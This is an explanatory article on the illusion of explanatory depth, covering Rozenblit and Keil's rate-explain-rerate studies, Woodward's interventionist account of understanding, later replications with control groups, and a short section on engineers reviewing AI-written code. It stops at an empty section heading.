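# The illusion of explanatory depth: how people overrate their understanding of devices and systems

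## What the illusion is and how understanding can be measured

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to overestimate how well they could explain the way something works. Psychologists have reported it for everyday devices, such as zippers and toilets, and for natural phenomena, such as earthquakes and snow. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named the illusion, published experiments in 2002 in which people rated their understanding of a thing, tried to explain it, and then rated their understanding lower. In *Folkscience* (2003), Keil argued more broadly that people get by on a skeletal idea of how the world works and mistake it for a detailed one.

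### What people know about a toilet

Most adults know that a flush toilet carries waste away, that pressing the handle starts the flush, and that a second flush does little good until the tank has refilled. This is functional understanding, which means knowing what a thing is for and how to use it.

Mechanistic understanding is knowing which parts a thing has and how they act on one another to produce what it does. Someone who has it for a household toilet can explain each step of the flush. At the bottom of the tank, a rubber flapper covers the outlet, and the water above presses it shut. The handle pulls a chain that lifts the flapper, which is buoyant and stays clear of the outlet until most of the water has rushed into the bowl, then settles back. As the water level in the tank falls, a float sinks with it and opens a valve on the supply pipe. Water runs in until the float rises far enough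 to close the valve again. The bowl has no moving parts. Behind it, the drain rises before it turns down, and the standing water reaches only as high as the top of that bend. When the tank empties quickly, the water fills the bend completely and forms a siphon. The column of water running down the far side pulls the contents of the bowl after it until air gets in and breaks the column.

The two people can use the toilet equally well. Telling them apart requires a what-if question, a question about what a system would do after an intervention. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of the system that leaves the other parts alone.

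Suppose a nick in the flapper's edge keeps it from sealing. Water seeps from the tank into the bowl, then over the bend into the drain, so the bowl doesn't overflow. As the water level in the tank drops, the float drops with it and opens the valve, which refills the tank. This cycle repeats day and night. The toilet still flushes unless the leak is very fast, so the owner may first notice the fault on the water bill. A person with only functional understanding may instead guess that the toilet will stop flushing or that the bowl will overflow.

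Or suppose someone shuts off the water supply, empties the tank, and tips a bucket of water into the bowl. Anyone who thinks of the handle as the thing that does the flushing will expect nothing much. But a bucket emptied quickly flushes the toilet, because the siphon needs only a sudden rush of water from any source. The same bucket poured slowly just trickles over the bend and leaves the waste behind. (A person who has lived through a burst water main may know the bucket trick and nothing about siphons, so one right answer proves little.)

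In English, "how it works" can refer to how to use a device or to its mechanism. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, describe someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks how it works. That person wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, people who claim to understand very well "how a toilet works" may be correctly reporting that they know how to use one. Researchers try to remove this ambiguity by showing people a detailed mechanistic explanation of a device before they rate anything. Zemla and Corral argue that anyone who then still rates the wrong kind of understanding has made an error of judgement, because the question is no longer ambiguous.

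### Overconfidence of other kinds

The illusion seems to be distinct from general overconfidence, which should make people overrate all their knowledge about equally. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, draw this distinction because some topics, such as the names of the world's capital cities, seem immune to the illusion. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, describe adults as much better at judging their knowledge of facts, procedures and narratives than their explanatory knowledge.

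The distinction also matters because some psychologists dispute the general finding of overconfidence, criticizing the theory and methods behind it. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, argues that Keil's experiments do not rest on the assumptions those critics reject. That seems right, though the rating task has its own weaknesses, discussed below.

Overestimating one's own understanding is different from wrongly ranking oneself above other people. A man who rates his understanding of toilets at 6 out of 7 but cannot explain how they work has overestimated himself, even if he believes that everybody else deserves a 7. A plumber who claims to understand toilets better than most people do is correct. The two errors may reinforce each other. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that the illusion plays some part in the Dunning-Kruger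 effect, the finding that most non-experts overestimate their skill at a wide range of tasks. But part of that effect is a statistical artefact, because people with extreme scores on one imperfect measure tend to score nearer the average on another, and researchers disagree about how large that part is.

### Knowing what would have been different

The philosopher James Woodward gives the best-developed reason for measuring understanding by answers to what-if questions rather than, say, by the number of parts a person can name. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), he argues that a relationship explains something if we could in principle use it for manipulation and control, so we must be able to learn from it how the outcome would change if somebody changed the cause. On this account, understanding why something happened means knowing what would have been different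 under an intervention.

His example is a barometer. Its reading falls before storms, so someone watching it can predict them quite well. But if someone picked readings at random and nailed the needle in place at each one, the storms would come and go as before. The reading therefore does not explain the storms, and atmospheric pressure explains both.

For Woodward, a change to a part counts as an intervention only if it affects the outcome solely through that part. If patients in a drug trial find out who is getting the drug, hope may help some of them recover, and the experimenter can no longer tell what the drug did. Similarly, an owner who replaces a toilet's flapper and supply valve together, and then finds the toilet quiet, has not learned which of them was at fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a natural process can also count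 as an intervention if it has the right causal form, so the account can cover causes that people cannot control, such as the moon's pull on the tides.

By this standard "it flushed because I pressed the handle" is a real explanation. It is a shallow one. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, say the same of "the car accelerated because Mary depressed the gas pedal", and they offer an account of what depth consists in. Take a rule of thumb for the height of a plant:

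Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here Y is the plant's height, X₁ is the amount of water, X₂ is the amount of fertilizer, a₁ and a₂ measure how much each contributes, and U stands for unknown sources of error. The rule gives roughly correct answers to questions about a little more water or a little less fertilizer, but it fails if somebody pours a large part of the season's water on the plant on the last day. A theory of the plant's physiology would give correct answers under many more changes, and that wider range makes it deeper.

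In this scheme, functional understanding has a narrow range. The handle produces a flush as long as the tank is full, the chain is on its hook and the drain is clear, but a person who has never seen inside the tank does not know that the flush depends on these conditions. If she overrates her understanding, her belief about the handle is still true, but she misjudges how far her knowledge extends.

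Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) reports wide agreement that merely linking an input to an output is not enough. A drug trial, for example, can show that a drug works without showing how. Some philosophers, including Carl Craver, hold that more relevant detail always makes an explanation better, while their critics answer that leaving detail out can improve it. This makes explanations hard to score because there is no agreement on whether a complete account of the toilet, for example, must include the chemistry of rubber. One practical limit is to include a detail only if it changes the answer to a what-if question that someone has reason to ask.

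Woodward set out his account at length in his 2003 book, *Making Things Happen*. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the charge that the account is circular, because it defines causes by means of interventions and an intervention is itself a kind of cause. Woodward replies that one can know the causal facts about the intervention without already knowing whether the cause in question has its supposed effect. The reviewer accepts this reply for a theory of how people test causal claims but doubts it for a theory of what those claims mean. Experiments on understanding need only the theory of testing.

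### Why it matters for repair

The difference between the two kinds of understanding hardly matters in daily use. Zemla and Corral note that people can ride a bicycle, and even work out that a loose chain is the problem, without completely understanding how the bicycle works. The difference becomes important when someone has to repair or alter the device. Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability and uses repair as one measure of it. By this measure, the more kinds of failure a person can fix, the better she understands the device.

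A toilet can hiss all night because its flapper leaks or because its supply valve fails to close. In the second case, water rises to the top of the overflow tube and runs down it into the bowl. An owner who knows this can shut off the supply and check the tank an hour later. If the water has dropped well below the top of the tube, the flapper leaks. If it is still at the top, the valve is faulty. Without knowing the mechanism, the owner can only buy parts until the noise stops or pay someone else to fix it.

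Overrating one's understanding makes this worse because it can lead people to stop learning too soon. Ylikoski distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding, the feeling of having grasped something. Following Keil, he treats that feeling as a signal to stop looking for more information. The signal is useful because nobody has time to learn everything about a toilet, but an owner who gets it too early may stop inspecting the tank and buy the wrong part.

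### Three yardsticks for a self-rating

A person who rates her understanding at 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 is giving an opinion. To find out whether the rating is too high, a researcher has to compare it with another measure of her understanding.

Most experiments compare a person's rating of their own understanding before they try to explain something (R1) with their rating afterward (R2). The rating drop is R1 − R2, so someone who goes from 6 to 4 has a drop of 2. R2 may be lower for reasons unrelated to explaining. Meyers and colleagues mention that people who hear the same question again may take it as a hint that they exaggerated, and that answers to subjective questions often start high and come down on a second asking. Experiments therefore need a no-explanation control, a group that rates its understanding twice and explains nothing in between. The drop also doesn't show whether R2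 is accurate, because a person who writes down a false explanation with full confidence will have no drop.

A researcher can instead have independent raters judge how much understanding the written explanation shows. Mills and Keil had adults rate explanations by children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. Raters see only what a person puts into words, so a mechanic who says little can score lower than someone who understands less but explains fluently.

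The remaining measure is performance on a test, such as what-if questions with known answers. A test can mislead because its questions may happen to cover the parts a person knows, or the parts she doesn't. Test scores are also hard to compare with self-ratings, since nobody can say how many right answers a rating of 5 out of 7 amounts to. Researchers get round this by asking people how sure they are of each answer, which lets them measure calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right.

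These measures can give different results for the same person. Imagine a woman who rates her understanding of a toilet at 6, struggles to write an explanation, and lowers the rating to 3. Raters also give her explanation a 3. Then she answers seven out of eight what-if questions about the toilet correctly. Ylikoski allows for this, since people can handle a thing, or predict what it will do, without being able to state what they know. She overestimated how well she could explain a toilet but could probably still repair one, although someone who saw only her rating drop would expect her to fail.

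### Code that a person reviews and did not write

AI-written code is code that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes at a person's request. The person may ask for a few lines in a chat and paste them in, or give the whole job to a coding agent, a language model that edits files, runs programs and corrects its own work over many steps. Either way, an engineer often reviews the code and decides whether it goes into the product, and that engineer or a colleague may have to change it months later.

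Suppose an agent has written the part of an online shop that charges a customer's card and tries again if the bank has not answered within thirty seconds. A reviewer runs it and the charge goes through. If a colleague then cut the wait to two seconds, the program would send a second charge before a slow bank had answered the first, and some customers would pay twice unless another part of the code marks both attempts as the same payment. A reviewer who knows only that the program charges cards could not predict this, like the person who knows only the handle.

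Some engineers use the term cognitive debt for the gap between how well people understand a piece of software and how well their work requires them to understand it. This gap can exist without any illusion, because a reviewer may know that she has not followed the code. To test directly whether engineers who review AI-written code overestimate how well they know what a change to it would do, researchers would need to ask them what-if questions about code they have already approved and record how sure they were of each answer. If reviewers rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the code, that would be indirect evidence, since it would show that they had become less confident in their understanding.

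## Experiments in which people rate, explain and rate again

Most research on the illusion uses the procedure from Rozenblit and Keil's 2002 paper, *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, which reports twelve studies. In Studies 1 to 6, people rated their understanding of devices lower after trying to explain them. Studies 7 to 10 compare this drop with the change in ratings for natural phenomena, facts, procedures and stories. Studies 11 and 12 examine why some devices produce a larger drop than others.

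### The procedure

In Study 1, Yale graduate students first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7. Rozenblit and Keil showed them examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding so that everyone would mean roughly the same thing by a given number. Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* describes a 7 as equivalent to a perfectly detailed mental blueprint, and a 1 as a vague image with almost no sense of the mechanism.

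Someone who deserves a rating of 1 for understanding a crossbow knows that pulling the trigger shoots the bolt. Someone who deserves a 4 might add that the bent bow stores the energy and that a catch holds the string until the trigger releases it. To deserve a 7, a person would also have to explain how the catch works. In many medieval crossbows, it is a small drum, called the nut, with a notch in its underside. The string pulls on the nut, but the tip of the trigger sits in the notch and keeps the nut from rolling forward. Pulling the trigger moves the tip out of the notch, so the nut rolls and the string slips off and drives the bolt.

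After this training, participants rated their understanding of 48 items, including zippers, can openers and sewing machines. Then they wrote explanations of four of them, with instructions to include every step in order and the causal link from each step to the next.

The hard part of explaining a device is saying how each step causes the next. "The slider pulls the teeth together" is true of a zipper, but it doesn't explain why the teeth stay together. On a typical metal zipper, each tooth has a bump on one face and a hollow on the other. The two rows meet at an angle inside the slider, which spreads the teeth just enough for a tooth from one row to slip between two from the other. After the slider passes, the rows straighten, the gaps close, and each bump sits in a neighbour's hollow. Someone who rated her understanding of zippers at 5 may write that the slider pulls the teeth together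 and then find that she has nothing to add.

Participants then rated their understanding again. Many later experiments stop here, but Rozenblit and Keil went on to ask a diagnostic question, which a person could answer correctly only by understanding the mechanism. For a cylinder lock, such a question might be how a burglar could open it without the key. The key turns a metal plug inside a fixed housing. Without the key, springs hold several pins across the boundary between the two, so the plug cannot turn. Each pin consists of two pieces, and the right key lifts all the pins until the joins between the pieces line up with the boundary. A burglar can do this one pin at a time. He twists the plug gently, and one pin jams before the others because the holes never line up perfectly. He pushes that pin up until its join reaches the boundary. The plug then turns very slightly, which keeps the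 upper piece from dropping back, and he moves on to the next pin.

Finally, participants read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding once more.

People who confidently write a false explanation may not lower their ratings afterward. The extra steps help because these people may discover their mistake when they can't answer the question or when the expert's explanation contradicts theirs. The rating that follows an expert's explanation needs careful wording, because reading a good explanation of a lock improves a person's understanding of locks. To measure the illusion, researchers need people to rate how well they understood locks before reading it.

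Participants rated their understanding lower after giving explanations than before, and the explanations were often poor. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, writes that people who try to explain cylinder locks, flush toilets or bicycles may come up with only one or two correct components, and are often unaware of the gaps until they try. Rozenblit and Keil's participants produced incomplete explanations. Popular accounts can make the failure sound more complete than it was. For example, Waytz (2017), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, imagines asking a hundred people on the street for a step-by-step explanation of a refrigerator and hearing silence or stammering.

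Trying to explain something probably reveals gaps in understanding more reliably than it reveals contradictions. Keil describes a child who is sure that all birds fly, that penguins are birds, and that penguins cannot fly. Nothing forces the child to compare these beliefs. He also cites experiments in which students who thought they had deeply understood a passage had missed outright contradictions in it. So a participant whose explanation of a lock contradicts itself may still be satisfied with it and leave her rating unchanged.

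### Other people, other items and a warning

Yale graduate students may be unusually sure of their knowledge, and a short list of devices may happen to include several that are harder to explain than they look. Rozenblit and Keil therefore repeated the experiment with other groups of people and other items, and ratings fell again.

Ratings might also drop because people rate themselves carelessly at first, when they expect nobody to check. To test this, Rozenblit and Keil warned some participants of the test before they gave their first ratings. The drop was smaller but still statistically significant, according to Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding*, a blog post that quotes the paper on this point. Carelessness therefore seems to account for only part of the usual drop.

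It is a little surprising that the warning did not have a larger effect, since a person who knows she will have to explain a zipper could try explaining it silently before she rates her understanding. Perhaps few people bother when they have 48 items to rate. Or perhaps they do try, but accept their silent explanations too easily, because "the slider pulls the teeth together" can feel like an answer until they have to write the next sentence.

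A fall from 5 to 3 could mean that the person's first rating was too high, or that it was about right and she became discouraged during a tedious writing task. Rozenblit and Keil had independent raters judge the explanations, which gives a measure of understanding that does not depend on the explainer's mood. Anyone who had seen the training examples would not give a 5 to an explanation that names only one or two correct parts of a lock. Such explanations are good evidence that at least some of the first ratings were too high.

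### Devices compared with capitals, films and recipes

In Studies 7 to 10, Rozenblit and Keil used the same method to test other kinds of knowledge. People rated their knowledge, demonstrated it, and rated it again. Depending on the study, they named capital cities, recounted the plots of films, described procedures such as baking a cake or making an international phone call, or explained how natural phenomena such as tides and rainbows come about, as in the studies of devices.

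*Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that people overestimated their knowledge of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures. Ratings for knowledge of capitals also dropped somewhat, according to Skeptophilia. For example, a participant might rate her knowledge of Australia's capital at 6, write "Sydney", and lower the rating when she learns that it is Canberra.

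The comparison rules out two simple explanations of the drop for devices. If general overconfidence caused it, ratings for films should drop as much as ratings for zippers. The drop also cannot come only from a habit of giving a lower number the second time someone asks, because people also rated films and recipes twice. The comparison therefore partly makes up for the lack of a no-explanation control in the twelve studies.

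The smaller drop in ratings for capitals also counts against embarrassment as the main cause. If people overrated their knowledge to avoid shame, the drop should have been larger for capitals, because most people would be more ashamed to get a well-known capital wrong than to admit that they cannot explain a zipper. Rozenblit and Keil rejected this explanation, although other psychologists have since argued that people overrate their knowledge more when a topic seems socially desirable to know about.

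The difference in how far ratings drop probably doesn't reflect how much people had to write, since a cake recipe has about as many steps as a decent explanation of a can opener. The rating scale is a more serious worry. Knowledge of a capital is close to all or nothing, so it is unclear what a person means by rating it at 4. She may mean that she has a fair chance of getting it right, whereas a 4 for a can opener means that she could explain some of it. A one-point drop therefore means different things for capitals and can openers, and comparing the sizes of the drops is only a rough guide. Comparing devices with procedures is safer, because a person can know part of a recipe or part of a mechanism.

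People who overrate their understanding of natural phenomena such as tides cannot be confusing that understanding with knowing how to operate a device, because people don't operate tides. They can make a related mistake, which *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, a study of teaching videos, describes as assuming that someone who understands a phenomenon at the level of observation also understands the underlying mechanism.

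Many people know that the moon causes the tides by pulling on the sea. That sounds like a mechanism, but it seems to predict one high tide a day, when the water faces the moon, and most coasts have two. The explanation leaves out that the moon's pull weakens with distance. The moon pulls hardest on the water on the near side, less on the Earth as a whole, and least on the water on the far side. The difference stretches the ocean in both directions along the line to the moon, and the turning Earth carries a coast through both bulges. A person who has lived by the sea all her life may have seen two tides a day without noticing that her explanation accounts for only one.

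### Why visible parts mislead

In Studies 11 and 12, Rozenblit and Keil looked for features of a device that go with a large overestimate of understanding. One was the ratio of visible parts to hidden parts. People overrated their understanding more for devices with a high ratio. For example, a bicycle with thirty visible parts and ten that can't be seen without taking it apart would have a ratio of 3, while a quartz watch with five visible parts and fifty hidden ones would have a ratio of 0.1.

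People overrate their understanding more when a device's parts are visible. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that they mistake what they can see in the device for what they know. A person standing next to a bicycle can follow the chain from the pedals to the rear wheel and see why pushing the pedals turns the wheel. When people have to explain a bicycle without one in front of them, they discover how little of this they remember. A microchip's workings are hidden, so fewer people suppose that they know how it works in the first place.

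Rozenblit and Keil compare the illusion of explanatory depth to a mistake about vision. People feel they take in a whole scene in detail and expect to notice if something in it changes, but in experiments they often miss large changes. The feeling of detail comes partly from being able to look again at any spot whenever they want, which they mistake for having a stored picture.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it in the 2002 paper is a correlation across devices. Devices with visible parts differ from sealed ones in other ways. They are more often mechanical rather than electronic, and people are more likely to have tinkered with them or to know the names of their parts. Any of these differences might raise the first rating. An experimenter could test the explanation better by showing some people a lock with a clear plastic housing and others the same lock in brass, then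 taking both locks away and asking for ratings. If visibility matters, the people who saw the clear lock should overrate themselves more, unless they also learned more from looking at it, which the experimenter would have to measure separately.

Visible parts also cannot fully explain the illusion, because people's ratings of their understanding dropped for natural phenomena too. People overrate their understanding of rainbows, for example, even though they cannot see light bending inside a raindrop.

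### Levels, end points and practice

Rozenblit and Keil proposed three further causes. One is that people confuse the levels of a mechanism. For example, many people who sew know that a sewing machine makes a stitch by locking an upper thread, which comes down through the needle, to a lower thread, which comes off a small spool called the bobbin. This account is correct at one level.

To lock two threads together, a sewing machine must pass one around the other, though neither has a free end. As the needle starts to rise, the upper thread forms a small loop, which a rotating hook below the cloth catches and carries around the bobbin. At a deeper level of explanation, shafts and gears keep the hook in time with the needle so that it arrives as the loop forms. Someone who knows only that the two threads lock together understands part of how the machine works, but that knowledge feels about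 as satisfying as knowing about the hook.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) argue in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* that people think about what a device does when they give the first rating and about its mechanism when they give the second. If so, a woman who rates her understanding of sewing machines at 6 and then at 3 may be right both times, because she has answered two different questions. The training with the scale should prevent this switch, but only if people keep the examples in mind through 48 ratings. A warning about the test should also make them think about the mechanism from the start. The drop did shrink under a warning but didn't disappear, which suggests that the switch explains only part of the effect. This is uncertain, because someone who expects to explain "how it works" may still have the wrong kind of explanation in mind.

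Another proposed cause is that explanations have no clear end point. A person asked for the capital of Peru either produces a name or doesn't, and a person retelling a film knows she has finished when she reaches the ending. But an explanation of a lock can stop at the key and the plug, or go on to the pins, or to why a steel spring returns to its shape. A person checking her understanding before rating it has no clear sign of how much detail she needs, so she can easily stop at the last level she knows and assume the explanation is complete.

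The last cause is lack of practice at explaining. People often retell films to their friends, and anybody who cooks finds out from the result whether she knows the recipe, but hardly anyone has had to explain a zipper. People who can't recall trying to explain a device have little to base a rating on except how familiar it feels. This account seems right, though incomplete. If it is right, people who regularly explain a device to others, such as instructors at a repair school, should judge their understanding of it more accurately than people who merely use it.

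These causes all fit the results of Studies 7 to 10, because films differ from devices on every count. Films have a clear end, people often retell them, and a viewer can know the plot without knowing anything deeper about how the events came about. Any of these differences could explain why ratings drop less for films, and the studies can't show how much each contributes. To separate them, researchers have to vary one at a time, as later experiments have tried to do.

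In a passage quoted by Skeptophilia, Rozenblit and Keil also thought that the illusion might be useful because it ends the search for ever deeper explanations. Keil later added that people can manage with coarse knowledge because they have a sense of who knows more. Someone who can't explain how a lock works can still recognize when it needs a locksmith and call one. This argument is strongest when people know they need help.

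### Children

Mills and Keil asked how early the illusion appears. They tested 48 children in each of kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade (roughly ages five, seven and nine). Children judged how well they understood something, tried to explain it, and then judged their understanding again. One study used devices, and the other used procedures as a comparison.

Second and fourth graders showed the illusion for devices but not for procedures. The contrast that Rozenblit and Keil had found in adults was therefore present by second grade. Children may well lose confidence when an unfamiliar adult asks them to explain themselves and then repeats the question, but if that had caused the drop in their ratings for devices, they should have become just as doubtful about procedures.

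A child's rating is harder to interpret when it doesn't fall. A kindergartner who says that a toaster works because it gets hot, and is satisfied with that explanation, may overrate her understanding more than a fourth grader does and still show no drop. The adults' ratings of the children's explanations can reveal such an overestimate. Children may also get better at noticing poor explanations as they grow older, in which case a larger drop in older children would partly reflect that improvement.

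## Replications and what the fall in ratings shows

Since 2002, psychologists have repeatedly found that people lower their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain something. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, lists results for devices, political policies, historical and economic issues, and mental disorders. The reason for the drop is less clear. In several experiments, trying to explain one item, such as a zipper, also lowered people's ratings for items they had not explained, such as a helicopter. The usual interpretation, that people discover a gap in their knowledge of the item they tried to explain, does not fully account for this.

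### How large the drop is

Psychologists usually report the drop as an effect size called Cohen's d:

d = (mean first rating − mean second rating) / standard deviation of the ratings

Later authors computed a d of about 0.49 from the 2002 data, meaning that ratings fell by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average). The figure is second-hand, so it is best treated as approximate. If the standard deviation is 1.9 points, ratings fell by a little under one point on the seven-point scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an average first rating would be higher than roughly 69 percent of the second ratings.

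Effect sizes from different papers are only roughly comparable because researchers don't all use the same standard deviation in this formula. In the first experiment by Meyers and colleagues, ratings of explained devices fell by 0.39 points. Dividing that drop by the standard deviation of the ratings gives a d of 0.20, but some researchers divide by the standard deviation of people's individual changes, which gives about 0.30.

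The drop in ratings also depends on the device, so the choice of devices affects how large an illusion a study finds. In *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, Wilson and Marsh had 51 people explain five devices. Ratings fell significantly for four of them, with effect sizes from 0.37 for can openers to 0.83 for car ignition systems.

### Ratings fall for devices that nobody explained

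In the usual procedure, people rerate only what they have explained. In the first experiment by Meyers and colleagues, 240 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, rated their understanding of six devices, explained one, and then rated all six again.

One of the devices was a quartz watch, and participants had to explain what happens between one movement of the second hand and the next. In a typical watch, the battery keeps a sliver of quartz vibrating 32,768 times a second. A chip counts the vibrations and sends one pulse each second to a tiny motor, which turns one step and moves the hand through a train of gears. Someone who can't get beyond "the battery moves the hand" has learned something about her knowledge of watches, but not about her knowledge of other devices, such as zippers.

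People who had explained one device also lowered their ratings of the other five. Failing to explain a watch might reasonably make someone doubt her knowledge of speedometers if the two seemed similar, so Meyers and colleagues also asked how similar the devices were to one another. Similarity did not predict the drop, but this was a weak test because people judged all the pairs to be about equally similar, with averages between 3.31 and 4.13 on a five-point scale.

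The second and third experiments added a control group that gave no explanations. People in this group copied out a description of a bedroom, about as long as a typical explanation, which was shown as an image so that they could not copy and paste it. The second experiment used the same six devices. The third kept the zipper and the speedometer and added snow, earthquakes, the effect of legal immigration on the American job market, and the effect of trade with China on the average American. The table gives mean ratings from all three experiments.

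| Experiment | What people rerated | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The device they had explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | Devices they had not explained | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | The device they had explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Devices they had not explained | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | All six devices, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
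| 3 | The item they had explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3 | Items they had not explained | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | All six items, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

People who copied text also lowered their ratings. In the second experiment, their ratings fell about half as much as ratings for an explained device. Without a control group, an experimenter would therefore have estimated the effect of explaining at about twice its real size. In the third experiment, the control group's ratings fell about 70 percent as much as ratings for an explained item.

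Ratings of the explained item fell more than ratings of the control items by 0.17 points in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third. The evidence for the first difference is weak. Meyers and colleagues report p = .046 from a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The more common two-tailed test would give about .09, above the conventional limit of .05. The evidence is much stronger for the unexplained items, whose ratings fell about a quarter of a point more than those of the control items in both experiments. This is partly because each person rerated five unexplained items, and an average of five ratings contains less noise than a single rating.

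Dropout may also have biased the results. In the second experiment, 156 people completed the explanation task and 172 the copying task. In the third, 119 and 145 did. Explaining is harder than copying, so some people probably gave up, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to examine themselves. Meyers and colleagues reply that more people seem to have dropped out of the third experiment, where the effects were smaller. This doesn't settle the question, because they also replaced four of the six items, which could itself have made the effects smaller.

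Roeder and Nelson had found the same spread in an unpublished 2015 manuscript, which Meyers and colleagues discovered only after finishing their own work. In one case, explaining how a national flat tax might work lowered people's ratings of how well they understood merit-based pay for teachers. Their results were mixed on whether ratings fell more for the explained item or for the others. They had no control condition in which people gave ratings without explaining anything, so repeated rating could have caused some of the drop.

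In Roeder and Nelson's study, explaining how to boil an egg lowered people's ratings of their understanding of other things about as much as explaining how a helicopter works did. If explaining the egg caused that drop, a feeling of failure is unlikely to be the reason, since most people can say how to boil an egg. But without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from explaining the egg. Wilson, discussing Roeder's 2016 dissertation on the same question, adds that the results of its last experiment include ratings for a device that the description of the method never mentions.

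Wilson's own experiment stayed closer to the original procedure. After the usual training with the scale, sixty-nine students rated twelve household devices. They then explained six of them, rerating each one right after explaining it, and finally rerated the other six. Average ratings fell from 4.12 to 3.40 across all twelve devices, with a larger drop for the unexplained ones. Wilson and Marsh published the experiment in a peer-reviewed paper, *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment* (2024), and suggest that people may overgeneralize from their failures.

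Wilson thought that participants in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues might have compared the six devices with one another because all the second ratings were on one page. Her participants rated one device at a time, and the spread still appeared. However, they always rated the unexplained devices last, after struggling through six explanations, so tiredness or discouragement might have lowered those ratings. Mixing the unexplained devices in with the explained ones could test this.

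### Four other reasons for a lower second rating

One possible reason for the drop is initial elevation, the tendency of first self-ratings to run high. If it were the whole explanation, control groups would show the full drop, but those in the second and third experiments showed only part of it. Meyers and colleagues note that earlier experiments with control groups usually found no drop in those groups, so the size of the initial elevation effect may depend on the procedure.

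The lower second rating is also not necessarily more accurate than the first. The average of two guesses tends to be closer to the truth than either guess alone, so if someone rates her understanding of speedometers at 5 and then at 3, the accurate rating may be 4.

People may also change what they mean by "understanding" between the two ratings, as Silk-Eglit and Kurtz argued about the original experiments. To prevent this, Meyers and colleagues told everyone in the second and third experiments, before both ratings, to judge how well they could explain each step and its link to the next. Ratings still fell, but the instruction also seems to have lowered the first ratings. In the first two experiments, which used the same six devices, the average first rating was 3.99 without the instruction and about 3.5 with it, a larger difference than the drop after explaining. People were not randomly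 assigned to one experiment or the other, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that first ratings are high partly because people have a looser kind of understanding in mind.

A third possibility is that people give the answer they think the experimenter expects. Someone who has just written two poor sentences about a sewing machine may feel foolish repeating her rating of 5. The copying task doesn't fully rule this out, because people who copied text had no failure to be embarrassed about. Meyers and colleagues argue that someone under this pressure would lower all her ratings together. In the third experiment, people who had explained a speedometer raised their rating of speedometers and lowered the rest, and the same thing happened with snow. This is only weak evidence against this possibility, because 119 people each explained one of six items, so only about twenty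 would have explained the speedometer.

A better test would compare two groups that each rate their understanding once, one before explaining and the other after. Nobody would answer the same question twice, so neither initial elevation nor a wish to seem consistent with an earlier answer could produce the difference. People might still rate themselves modestly after a poor explanation to please the experimenter, but they would have no earlier rating to revise.

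The remaining possibility is that a failed explanation makes people feel less knowledgeable in general. This would explain why ratings also fall for items people didn't explain. A control group that copies text instead of explaining can't rule it out, because copying text doesn't make anyone feel ignorant. Meyers and colleagues distinguish two versions of this idea. In one, people have a separate illusion about each device or phenomenon, and failing to explain one makes them doubt their understanding of the others. In the other, people have no special illusion about explanations, only a general overconfidence that failing at anything reduces.

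In Rozenblit and Keil's studies, participants' ratings of how well they knew recipes and films barely fell, which seems to be evidence against general overconfidence. But the participants had just demonstrated that they knew the recipe. None of them tried to explain a zipper and then rerated their knowledge of how to make chocolate chip cookies. Meyers and colleagues propose an experiment along these lines. If ratings for cookies fell as much as ratings for helicopters, the drop would look like a general loss of confidence.

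Some evidence does connect the drop to the particular thing a person explained. Wilson asked people what percentage of the possible information each of their explanations contained, and had assistants count the causal links in each one. A link is one part acting on another, such as "the chain lifts the flapper." Ratings fell further for devices that people had explained badly. Wilson estimated that if someone judged one of their explanations 30 percent complete and another 60 percent complete, their rating would fall about one point more for the first device. The number of links had a smaller effect, and it would take about thirteen extra links to make a one-point difference.

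The quality of people's explanations did not predict how far their ratings fell for devices they had not explained. If a general feeling of ignorance caused the whole fall, the people who explained worst should have lost the most confidence on all the devices, although with 69 participants Wilson could have missed a moderate relationship. The result for perceived completeness also needs some caution, because someone who has just rated her understanding of toilets a 2 is unlikely to call her explanation 80 percent complete, whatever caused the low rating. The count of links avoids this problem because other people did the counting.

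Trying to explain something probably has two effects. It makes people less confident about how things work in general, and it shows them how much they know about the thing they tried to explain, which can raise or lower their rating of it. Someone who explains a speedometer better than she expected is reassured about speedometers but not about helicopters. This would explain why ratings can fall further for devices people haven't tried to explain, and why a few ratings rise. It would also make the drop a poor measure of one person's gap in knowledge about a particular device. If someone can repair a toaster but lowers her rating for toasters after failing to explain a zipper, her second rating is less accurate than her first.

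### Considering an explanation without giving one

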